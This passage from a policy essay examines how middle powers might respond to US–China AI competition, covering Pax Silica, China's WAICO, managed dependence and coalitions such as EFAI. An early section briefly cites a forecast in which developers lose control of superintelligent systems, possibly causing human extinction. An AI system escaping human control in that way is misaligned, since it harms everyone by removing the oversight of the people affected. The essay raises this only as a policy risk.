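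*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, reaches a bleaker conclusion from stronger assumptions. The first is that countries fail to agree on any effective way to prevent dangerous AI development. The second is that AI comes to automate the main bottlenecks in AI research. Whoever has the best AI for AI research then also improves fastest, so their lead can only grow. The third is that this lead translates into overwhelming military capability, which the paper calls a decisive strategic advantage.

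Under these conditions the superpowers race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The authors foresee three possible results: one superpower gains permanent dominance, a losing superpower attacks its rival's AI programme and starts a major war, or the developers lose control of their systems, which could cause human extinction.

Middle powers can do little about any of this alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would build domestic supply chains within a handful of years. It may take longer, since CFR expects advanced chipmaking to move to the United States slowly. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them against a research programme would be hard to define and even harder to make credible.

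The remaining strategy is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the patron has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war, and then choose to respect its ally's sovereignty. If a government gave each of these four conditions a 70 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones had been met, the wager would have about a 24 percent chance of success.

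The last condition explains why a country might lose its independence even if its patron won. Ordinary allies have some influence because the stronger partner needs their bases, markets, components or soldiers, and because they can threaten to leave. A state with superintelligence might need none of these. It could break any promise it made during the race, and the ally would have no recourse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a change from anarchy (the absence of a government above states) to hierarchy.

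Forethought suggests that the patron could limit in advance what it can do to weaker countries. American developers might build a superintelligence that refuses to crush middle powers, or the United States might put data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space. Either commitment would have to be in place before the American lead became decisive, and weaker countries would need some way to verify it. The reported terms of Pax Silica include nothing like either commitment.

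The wager is also a poor argument for choosing a side. War between the superpowers or a loss of control over AI would harm allies and neutral countries alike, so an alliance protects against neither. An alliance helps only if the chosen power wins and treats its allies better than neutral countries, and it could do harm if the other side wins. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers form a coalition to stop the race instead of making this wager.

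The race itself is not certain either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a superpower's own interests, although it says the opportunity for one currently looks limited. Amadori and colleagues also acknowledge that their forecast applies less well if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, in which case no single factor would decide the outcome. They still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automate much of those countries' economies, a much weaker claim than permanent subordination.

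### From dependence to alignment

Even if most countries come to depend on American or Chinese AI, they will align politically only if several other conditions all hold.

The case holds only if the best models are much more useful than the second best. Winter-Levy and Leicht say that the success of any strategy depends on this above all, and they leave the answer open. Open-weight models are the main reason for doubt, because a developer cannot take back a model that a country has already downloaded. This is a particular problem for the idea of a Chinese bloc, since the models China gives away give it much less control over their users than a service it could switch off. China also has little computing power to offer in place of American services. A country is therefore more likely to face American conditions than a choice between two equally demanding powers.

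The supplier's threat also has to be credible. Leicht says an AI exporter can overcharge a dependent customer, ration its supply or cut it off. He considers a complete cut-off a last resort, because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), points out that investors in American data centres are counting on a global market, and would not spend $100 billion on a site that could serve only a hundred approved companies. American export controls nevertheless took Anthropic's Fable model off the market in June 2026, though they affected American customers too. Rationing is probably the more useful political tool, because a supplier can blame it on a shortage of chips.

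The argument also requires that a dependent country have little to threaten in return. The evidence supports this more than one might expect. The blogger guywj argues in *The Future’s Not Set* that even ASML's monopoly, about as strong a chokepoint as any middle power could hope for, gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in the negotiations over export controls. The United States could apply pressure through security, finance and trade, and the Dutch had no equivalent.

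The Emirates did better with their chip agreement. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes them as dependent on American technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Few countries have as much capital and energy to bargain with.

Finally, the supplier has to want political alignment rather than money or market access. The British case is ambiguous because Washington used a technology deal to seek a concession on food standards, a trade issue rather than one of foreign or security policy. The deal was still stalled in February 2026, so the episode is better evidence that Washington is willing to apply pressure than that Britain is willing to yield.

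Governments may, however, adjust before anyone asks them to. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) applies the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape others' choices without giving orders. A ministry that expects to need American chips might quietly exclude a Chinese supplier from a tender. It would be aligning with the United States without having been threatened, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary commercial decision.

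Winter-Levy and Leicht do not say that every country must attach itself to one power. They say that lasting marginalisation is avoidable, and they urge Washington to make bandwagoning attractive by giving up aggressive attempts to exploit access. They want allies to hold inputs and industries that the United States needs, so that each side depends on the other. Leicht is more hopeful about the use of AI than about its development. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Because much remains uncertain, Winter-Levy and Leicht advise middle powers not to lock themselves into any single strategy, and to avoid any that would cut off their access to imported frontier models.

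## What Washington and Beijing offer, in their own terms

Winter-Levy and Leicht want Washington to make its bloc worth joining. American officials already say they offer safety and prosperity among trusted partners, while Chinese officials promise to help countries that have so far gained little from AI. Both governments are trying to recruit other countries, so their speeches are better evidence of how they want to be seen than of what those countries will receive.

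### The American export strategy

The White House set out its strategy in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In the foreword, President Trump wrote that the United States had to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to a PYMNTS news summary, *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, Washington would tighten export controls to keep American AI from its adversaries and offer full AI stacks to allies that join "America's AI Alliance". The offer partly reflects a worry that countries unable to get American technology will buy Chinese technology instead.

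The same day, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), in which he argued that worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models would strengthen alliances and secure American dominance. American standards could tie countries to the United States, just as WAICO's could tie them to China.

The order led to the American AI Exports Program, which the Department of Commerce runs. Companies form a consortium and propose a "full-stack" package that includes hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for a particular sector. If the department designates the package, American officials present it to foreign governments, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. A health ministry could then buy a working system from one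 group of suppliers instead of negotiating separately for chips, cloud services and a model.

The US Department of Commerce invited applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026 (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026) and received 78 (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a designated package may receive priority in government advocacy and export licence review, as well as referrals for federal financing.

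These benefits go to the American sellers. A foreign buyer gains only indirectly, if a licence arrives sooner or a federal loan lowers the price, but a referral may not lead to a loan and a priority review can still end in refusal. The programme is best understood as export promotion, which may suit countries that can pay but does little for others.

Buyers may have more bargaining power than the language of dominance suggests. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI depends on the ability to export it to allies. If he is right, Washington has reason to care when a large customer threatens to buy elsewhere.

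### Helberg's case for Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, who convened the San Francisco signing, has made the fullest case for joining the American side. He said at CSIS, an American think tank, that Pax Silica was an economic security coalition of the most technologically advanced economies. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) records a speech and discussion at a think-tank event in January 2026, where he explained the details. New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that he described AI supply chains as a matter of survival in testimony to Congress the following month.

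Helberg first claims that trusted suppliers protect a country from coercion. He said that America's opponents had turned AI supply chains into weapons, and that "dependency is being used as a leash". He blamed Chinese export controls for a crisis that had shown companies how little they knew about their own suppliers. A chip designer sends its plans to a manufacturer and gets chips back, often without learning where the minerals in them came from.

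He proposed that members agree on "dependency caps" and lower them over time. If a group of countries that buys 90 percent of a mineral from China agreed on a cap of 70 percent, its manufacturers would have to find another 20 percent elsewhere. That would give new mines and refineries a more certain market. The manufacturers would probably pay more, at least at first.

The caps would do little if Chinese producers could bankrupt the new suppliers, so Helberg also wants rules against dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. If a new refinery needs $60 a kilogram to cover its costs, an established producer can sell at $40 until the refinery closes, then raise its price. A tariff on the cheap imports could keep the refinery open, but it would also raise costs for factories that use the material.

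These measures could reduce China's leverage over members over several years, but they would not help a member that lost its supplies next month. Helberg put the group's share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity at roughly 76 percent, a figure that probably includes Taiwan, which had taken part without signing. Most of the group's weakness is in its supply of minerals.

Helberg said little about dependence on the United States. He wants "everyone on the American stack", and compared AI with an app store, which is worth more when it has more apps. He described the American system as one of free and fair competition, which is presumably why he doesn't consider dependence on it a leash. But a country that moved from Chinese to American suppliers would still have a foreign supplier that could cut it off, and would rely on American restraint to prevent that.

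### Growth before regulation

Helberg's second claim is that regulation prevents countries from sharing in the growth from AI. His main example is the European Union. He said the American economy was growing at about 5 percent a year and the EU's at 1 percent or less, and that Europe's AI law "basically ensures" that Europe will not have an AI industry. Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he told the EU to work with Washington on technology policy or fall a generation behind.

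Europe's small output of notable models gives this some support, but Helberg's growth figures are weak evidence. The American figure was probably a single quarter's growth converted to an annual rate, which can be far higher than growth over a full year. He also said Europe had grown slowly for more than a decade, but its AI law only came into force in 2024. Older regulations may have held European companies back, but so may expensive energy, an ageing population and a shortage of venture capital.

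Joining Pax Silica does not seem to require accepting the argument. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration two months after Helberg's attack, and the EU still has its AI law. Helberg had already said in January that the two sides disagreed deeply on software and AI but were much closer on supply chains.

### What members would receive, and on what terms

The third claim is that members gain chips, investment and a role in the supply chain. Helberg gave the example of Singapore, which by his count makes about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors. He considers its ports more sophisticated than America's, so it could help design an automated system for moving goods between members. He planned to start with pilot projects between two or a few countries and extend the ones that worked.

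Private companies would run the projects, and governments would remove obstacles for them. Washington was also discussing preferential access to markets, starting with minerals. This could be valuable, but Washington was not promising supply. Helberg said that the old security concerns about exporting the most advanced technology remained, and that he was looking for safeguards that would allow more exports.

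Some of the investment would also go to the United States. Helberg spoke of working with foreign investors to build infrastructure "right here in the US". He said the United States was involved in every project so far, and that most of the final customers were American companies such as Nvidia and Apple. A member might well profit, but mostly as a supplier to American companies.

In January, Helberg was relaxed about countries that also did business with China. He said anyone who applied a purity test would quickly run out of friends. He preferred to "trust but verify" by asking partners to adopt strict standards and safeguards.

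By August the State Department had taken a harder line, drafting a letter to warn signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that joining China's framework would probably exclude them from the American-led coalition. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) quotes the draft, which Reuters saw: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Officials also called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment rather than a subscription. If Washington enforced this, joining the coalition would become a form of alignment, because a country would have to give up a diplomatic relationship to stay in it.

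### The objection to Washington

A supplier is trustworthy if its customers can count on deliveries even when the two sides disagree about other things. The Trump administration has used technology to seek concessions on other subjects. For example, it suspended a technology deal with Britain over food standards. Members of Congress raised a wider version of this problem at Helberg's February hearing. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026) describes the administration as courting allies while alienating them with tariffs and rhetoric about Greenland and Canada.

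When a Politico reporter asked Helberg whether Trump's erratic foreign policy was keeping allies away, he said the policy had made the whole effort possible. He called tariffs "probably our biggest source of leverage" and said that foreign leaders liked and respected the president. The tariffs haven't stopped Pax Silica from growing. It had nine signatories when he spoke and has roughly tripled since.

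Still, his answer partly supports the objection. If tariffs helped bring countries in, some may have signed to avoid punishment rather than because they trusted the United States. Signing a non-binding text commits a country to little, so it is a poor measure of how far that country would rely on American supplies.

Defenders of the administration could reply that all governments link one issue to another, and that an ally can accept hard bargaining from a country that also helps to defend it. This is reasonable for trade in general but less convincing for a coalition whose main promise is freedom from economic pressure. Washington could answer the objection better by giving members a written guarantee of access to chips, with narrow exceptions for security, but the declarations contain no such guarantee.

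Partners may also wonder why they should guard technology that the United States sells to China. In a briefing on Pax Silica, Helberg defended the administration's approval of some Nvidia sales there as part of keeping America ahead in innovation while spreading its technology, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Washington can consistently approve these sales and ask partners for restrictions if it sells China only weaker chips. But an ally that has turned away Chinese customers at American request could reasonably feel that it is giving up sales while Nvidia is allowed to make them.

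### AI as a shared good

Chinese officials present AI as belonging to everyone. China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Xinhua's translation, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a potential "international public good". The plan followed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026).

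Xi supported the idea with history in his July speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the day after WAICO's founders signed their agreement. He began with the American workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name in 1956, and credited scientists around the world with the progress since. He called AI an asset that contains "humanity's collective wisdom". This seems to imply, though he did not say so, that no country has the right to keep the benefits of this common work for itself.

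Economists use "public good" more narrowly, for something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. An open-weight model comes close, because a university in Nairobi can download one without taking anything from its users in Shanghai. But the university needs chips and electricity to run the model, and those used by one data centre are not available to another. AI as a whole is therefore only partly a public good, and WAICO has not promised to supply the scarce chips and electricity.

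Chinese officials also use the phrase for things a major power provides to other countries. Xi made three such promises. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. It would set up AI application centres with six regional and political groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, China's AI-based weather-warning system.

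The training programme is modest: if China spread the places evenly over 100 countries, each would get ten a year. Ten trained people could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but they are too few to build a national workforce. China held one such workshop at Peking University in September 2026, with representatives from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). At the opening, Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, warned that letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI would make the rich richer and lead to conflict.

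Xi encouraged open source too, but he did not promise that Chinese developers would keep releasing their models. Companies such as DeepSeek decide what to release, and countries that rely on their models have no right to future ones. The companies might stop releasing them if they found a more profitable strategy or if their government objected.

At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on 16 July 2026, a reporter mentioned The Economist's description of Chinese open-source AI as a trap. The spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China opposed technological blockades and wanted developing countries to have more of the benefits of AI, but he gave no assurance about future models. Asked whether China was rebuilding a "tribute system" in Asia, he said that countries of every size were equal and should seek "mutual success, not one-way dependence".

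The conference where Xi spoke was also a trade fair. More than 1,100 companies took part, according to PBS, and Huawei exhibited its latest AI computing system. Like the US government, the Chinese government hopes helping other countries use AI will create customers for its companies. Xi also asked countries to align their technical standards and governance rules, a goal close to the one in Trump's executive order.

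### Beijing against exclusive groupings

China's second argument is that technology groupings should be open to all. Xi opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, by which he meant using it to put one country's security above others'. When reporters asked about the State Department's draft letter in August, Lin said that China opposed taking sides and that every country could choose its own partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). This position appeals to countries that want to hedge, and it suits China because a country that can join both groupings can join China's without giving up American chips.

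Beijing has applied the argument to specific projects. When asked in September about the American cargo-verification pilot in Panama, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that exclusive groupings would not help Latin American and Caribbean countries develop their technology, as Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports.

China replied briefly to the San Francisco Declaration at the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on 16 November 2026. Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and rejected ideological dividing lines and exclusive groupings. She did not threaten retaliation or name any of the signatories, perhaps because she had just been discussing the coming summit of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents.

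Zhang Mengran went further in a Chinese-language commentary for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, arguing that AI depends on programmers, factories and customers in many countries. Zhang said removing China from supply chains would raise costs, slow development and deprive foreign companies of a large market. Zhang also cited an Associated Press report that American export controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow.

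The point about cost is strong. Even supporters of Pax Silica would have to accept much of it, since second sources of supply are usually more expensive, but they regard the extra cost as insurance. Zhang's other claims are harder to reconcile with each other. Citing the Elcano Royal Institute in Spain, Zhang dismisses Pax Silica's founding declaration as a non-binding political signal, yet treats the newer text, which is also non-binding, as a threat to the global division of labour.

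### The objection to Beijing

China restricts exports of rare earths and related technology, which is one reason Pax Silica exists. China can be accused of hypocrisy because it condemns blockades while requiring licences for materials that chipmakers everywhere need. Chinese officials usually reply that their controls are lawful, are not bans, and respond to American restrictions. The last point has some merit, because Washington began restricting advanced chips first. But factories in Europe and Japan also need Chinese minerals, and their owners had no say in American policy.

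Zhang's commentary is more candid. China will not close its door because others build walls, Zhang writes, but it will not let others control critical links either. American officials could take a similar position on minerals.

Critics also question how inclusive WAICO can be when China proposed it, hosts it and was the first to ratify its treaty. Lin answered at the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on 17 July 2026 that WAICO responded to demand from developing countries and would support the work of the United Nations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to a UN transcript.

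His welcome makes it harder to dismiss WAICO as a Chinese front, although it does not make WAICO a UN body. It is hard to tell from WAICO's open membership who will make its decisions. Helberg defended American leadership of Pax Silica by saying that "someone has to lead". China could say the same about WAICO, but its leadership would be harder to defend because it presents WAICO as an alternative to domination by a great power.

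### What different countries would gain

A poor country with few minerals would probably gain more from China's offer in the short run. Togo, for example, could send officials to be trained, apply for the weather-warning system and use open-weight models without paying for a licence. The American packages are commercial products, and Helberg acknowledged that American companies do very little trade with Africa because its markets are small. He said the government was encouraging them to do more there, even at lower margins. A package with federal financing could still be worth more than a few training places, because it would include computing equipment, which China has not promised to give away. Until Togo is offered a package at a price it can afford, it gives up little by joining WAICO.

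The American offer is much stronger for a rich ally. Japan and Britain need leading chips and access to frontier models, not Chinese training courses. Their companies could also sell materials, machines and services to other members. In return, their governments would have to act on what they signed in San Francisco and perhaps accept more expensive minerals. China can offer them little except its market, but a company that sells much of its output there may have good reason to ask its government to go slowly.

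A mineral exporter may be in the best position, because both powers want what it has. The American side offers preferential access to a rich market and protection against dumping, which could make new mines profitable. China, which has most of the world's refining capacity, offers an established buyer, though through ordinary trade rather than WAICO. Neither offer guarantees that the exporter will move beyond mining. Helberg described the system as taking minerals out of Africa to places that already had refineries, and then to factories elsewhere. A government that wants its own refinery would have to make it a condition of the sale.

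Mineral exporters may also find it easier to deal with both sides. Helberg was asked in January about mineral-rich countries with good relations with China, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. He said he probably would not rule them out, because minerals are much less sensitive than chipmaking. All three have since signed the WAICO agreement, and membership could count against them under the approach in the August draft. Washington would then have to decide whether excluding a country from Pax Silica was worth losing its minerals.

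## The case that countries can stay unattached or band together

Critics of the two-bloc forecast mostly accept that the United States and China control the best AI, but they deny that every other country must therefore follow one of them. Some want each country to spread its dependence across several suppliers, and some want middle powers to pool their strengths. Others reject both blocs as unjust, whatever either offers. These positions can conflict. For example, a coalition of rich countries could build its own frontier model and still take minerals and data from poor countries on bad terms.

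### Managed dependence

In *The Great AI Game*, Johannes Späth (2026) argues that countries should manage their dependence instead of trying to escape it. He works at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), which produced the analysis in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry. Späth defines AI sovereignty as autonomous control over every layer of the stack, and thinks virtually no state can achieve it, however much it spends. A country that needs oil can buy it from many sellers, but some layers of AI have only one or two suppliers. Governments can still choose whom to depend on, spread the risk where there are several suppliers, and negotiate the terms.

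Späth thinks states have real bargaining power over compute and talent, where several firms compete, but where one firm has a monopoly, they can only accept the dependence or go without. A health ministry that followed his advice might rent capacity from an American cloud, keep its records in a format a European provider could also use, and test an open-weight model as a backup. Moving would still be expensive, but the American provider would know the ministry could leave.

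Späth also argues that most countries are not in the same contest as the superpowers. For the United States and China, second place at the frontier is a serious loss that grows over time. Other states need AI that is good enough for particular jobs, such as guiding drones, organising supplies or automating factories, and they can usually get it by adapting an open-weight model. He compares the gap between closed and open models to a rubber band. A leading laboratory stretches it by spending heavily, and open models snap back within three to six months. Open models catch up partly through distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. American companies are trying to prevent this, but Späth doubts they can do so reliably.

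Späth's military examples only partly support his argument. Advanced Ukrainian drones can lock onto a target using a camera and an onboard computer, even after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A mid-sized country could copy that. But Späth also describes an American system that helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. That system used Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and processed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day at its peak. A country with a downloaded model and a modest data centre would struggle to match it.

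Whether AI is sufficient therefore depends on the job. A tax office needs a model that can read tax returns, and it is no worse off if someone else has a better one. But a bank has to stop whatever its attackers are using, so it needs better AI as the leading models improve. Späth's argument is strongest for public services and weakest for cybersecurity and war.

He accepts that the rubber band is a pattern from the recent past and not a law. If distillation stopped working, countries that had built their plans on open models would be stranded. He also expects more capable systems to cost more to run, which would make compute matter more, even to countries that train no models.

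The Express Tribune's *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?*, a commentary by a Malaysia-based academic, argues that a government can remain diplomatically non-aligned, but its neutrality becomes "largely rhetorical" once its institutions depend on one country's cloud, chips, models and security software. It recommends that governments require interoperable systems and portable data in public contracts, and keep the legal right to change vendors. These measures would help against a supplier that raised its prices, but much less against an American export control if all the good suppliers were American. In that case the country would need a model on its own machines, and would have to accept worse service to keep some service.

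### Coalitions of complementary countries

In *Davos 2026*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), made the best-known appeal for middle powers to act together. He told the World Economic Forum that great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that complying would not keep other countries safe. He used the Czech dissident Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer who, to avoid trouble, displays a communist slogan he doesn't believe in. Carney said that countries had been doing the same when they praised the rules-based order while knowing its faults, and that it was time to stop.

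His main argument is that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon bargains from weakness and competes with similar countries "to be the most accommodating". He says these countries can share the cost of independence if they combine, because investing jointly is cheaper than each country protecting itself separately.

Carney wants different coalitions for different issues, an approach he calls "variable geometry", rather than a single permanent bloc. For example, Canada would join buyers' clubs for critical minerals and work with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the largest cloud companies). He also mentioned a new strategic partnership with China, so his third path does not exclude deals with a superpower.

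In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Siyi Liu of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy favours small groups in which each country contributes strength at a different stage of production. The aim is "balanced interdependence", with leverage spread evenly enough to deter coercion.

Liu's example is photonics, the use of light to carry data, in advanced AI chips. Soitec of France specialises in the substrate on which manufacturers build the components, Tower Semiconductor of Israel in wafers, and Lumentum of the United States and Sivers Semiconductors of Sweden in lasers. If these companies need one another, a government that cuts off the foreign ones also hurts its own industry. But Lumentum is American, so the example supports interdependence with the United States more than independence from it.

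Middle powers can also coerce each other. Liu recalls that Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and that South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Japan probably lost some of its leverage by using it, which should discourage others from doing the same. But the dispute happened even though both countries were American allies with good reason to cooperate. Countries whose industries complement each other still need a reason to trust one another.

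### Joint projects with money behind them

Many plans for joint AI development are still proposals. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. This international laboratory would train open base models and give them away as public infrastructure. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution based on Europe's particle physics laboratory, with ultimate control left to member countries. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a competitive frontier model as feasible if countries pool their compute, talent and data.

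In December 2026 seven countries launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) in Paris, which Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls a historic public-private initiative. The non-profit lab will use public computing time, and private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

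The private pledges come to €160 million a year, while Leicht's estimate for a serious attempt at the frontier works out to about $125 billion a year, several hundred times as much. Public computing time will add to EFAI's resources but cannot close that gap. The laboratory might find cheaper methods and keep some researchers in Europe, but it is unlikely to replace OpenAI or Anthropic as a supplier.

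A second project is commercial. Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments, agreed in September 2026 to merge with Aleph Alpha of Germany. Cohere (2026) advertised the result as the first transatlantic sovereign AI solution. The merged company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reported that the merger still needed regulatory approval.

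Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, will invest €500 million and provide computing capacity, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). In October the Canadian government promised up to C$1.6 billion more, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

Cohere has annual recurring revenue of $240 million. Its models can run on a customer's own machines, which suits a ministry that wants to keep its data in the country. But Aleph Alpha, its merger partner, had already moved from frontier models to software that helps organisations use AI, so the merger gives Cohere a European base and a large investor more than it combines two frontier laboratories.

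Governments have also signed looser agreements. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Two months later, Canada and Finland agreed to explore work on compute and frontier models, which falls well short of funding a model (Government of Canada, *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026).

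### The problem of imported chips

Members of all these projects still depend on American chips. Nvidia has invested in Cohere. OECD material on public computing in Europe highlights Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which uses 24,000 Nvidia GPUs. Japan's Noetra, a national project developing models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) acknowledges that Noetra will therefore remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

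Leicht concludes in *The Moonshot* that if frontier AI is as important and the United States as volatile as they seem, a sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre".

Brookings proposes a more modest aim, which it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would build their own capacity at selected layers and accept dependence at others. They could keep chip reserves, make their software easier to move and hold open-weight models as a fallback. This is a reasonable reply to Leicht, because a chip embargo would take longer to hurt than losing a foreign AI service. An embargo would stop a country from expanding or replacing its data centres, but its existing chips could keep running for years.

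Brookings also proposes that middle powers concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, ports and other critical systems, where American platforms are less established than in offices. Chinese companies are strong competitors, since China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, and middle powers would lose a contest on price. But a grid operator may refuse a Chinese controller at any price. Japanese machinery, South Korean memory chips and European industrial customers could together support a business that none of them could sustain alone. The plan does not try to match the most advanced models, so it would do little for a country that needed the best one.

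### Who pays, who hosts and who leaves

A coalition has to decide where to put the data centres, whose company should lead and who should pay. European governments already compete over all of this. Canada invested in Cohere on the condition that the company keep its Canadian headquarters, create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030 and commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. Schwarz Group is building a data centre for up to 100,000 AI chips in Germany. Giving each partner a headquarters can work for two countries, but a coalition of ten that did so would lose much of the benefit of pooling.

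Independent capacity also costs more than rented capacity, and the money could have gone to helping companies use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* contrasts the C$2 billion the Canadian government has committed with the C$13 billion Meta is investing in a single data centre in Alberta.

Brookings suggests giving members access in proportion to the money, energy, data or orders they contribute. A supermajority would approve large allocations, so that no single country could block them. Airbus is the encouraging precedent because it had a balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared data and cloud infrastructure, never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. It had a standards association but little capital, and no single party was responsible for a product.

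Governments could find much of the money in their existing purchasing budgets. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public funding on offer for Europe's planned AI "gigafactories". RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends shared procurement and common standards. But even one percent is ambitious, because most public purchasing has nothing to do with AI. Trade rules also limit how far governments can favour suppliers from particular countries.

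The hardest problem is that a great power can make separate offers to members. Suppose ten countries would each gain 5 from a project that needs at least eight of them. Washington offers a chip deal worth 6 to each of the first three countries to leave. Those three do better by leaving, the project fails, and the other seven get nothing. Washington has spent 18 to prevent a gain of 50. Since no country wants to be among the seven, the offer could also start a rush to leave, which is the competition to be accommodating that Carney described.

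Washington can also threaten countries with licence conditions on chips or pressure through security relationships. Brookings observes that the State Department's draft letter to signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement never names China and objects to "duplicative initiatives" in general, which could include one run by middle powers.

Penalties for leaving would help hold a coalition together. If a member that left lost contracts and access worth 2, the chip deal in the example would be worth only 4, and a member that trusted the others to stay would stay too. A member that expected the others to leave would still take the deal, so the coalition would need binding commitments before the offers arrived. Brookings would make access to shared compute and contracts depend on continued contributions. It would also give members less reason to leave by letting them work with American and Chinese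 companies, provided they did not divert shared assets or weaken the coalition's security. The flexibility that makes Carney's coalitions easier to start may also make them easier to abandon.

### Non-alignment as a matter of justice

Some critics think better terms or stronger coalitions would not address the main wrong. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies are turning human life into data and taking it as raw material. They call this data colonialism and mean the term literally. European empires treated inhabited land as free for the taking, and technology companies now treat people's words, movements and relationships in a similar way. Couldry and Mejias accept that the methods and the degree of violence differ, but think the dispossession serves the same function. They see centres of this power in both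 the United States and China, so a country cannot escape it by switching from one to the other.

The argument extends to other inputs. Späth reports that companies which have used up much of the Western and East Asian internet are looking for data in Africa, Latin America and South Asia. A developer might train a model on Swahili newspapers, then charge Kenyan schools to use it. The complaint about labour is similar. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for an OpenAI contractor took home less than $2 an hour. Helberg's supply chain, in which African minerals are refined elsewhere, is another example.

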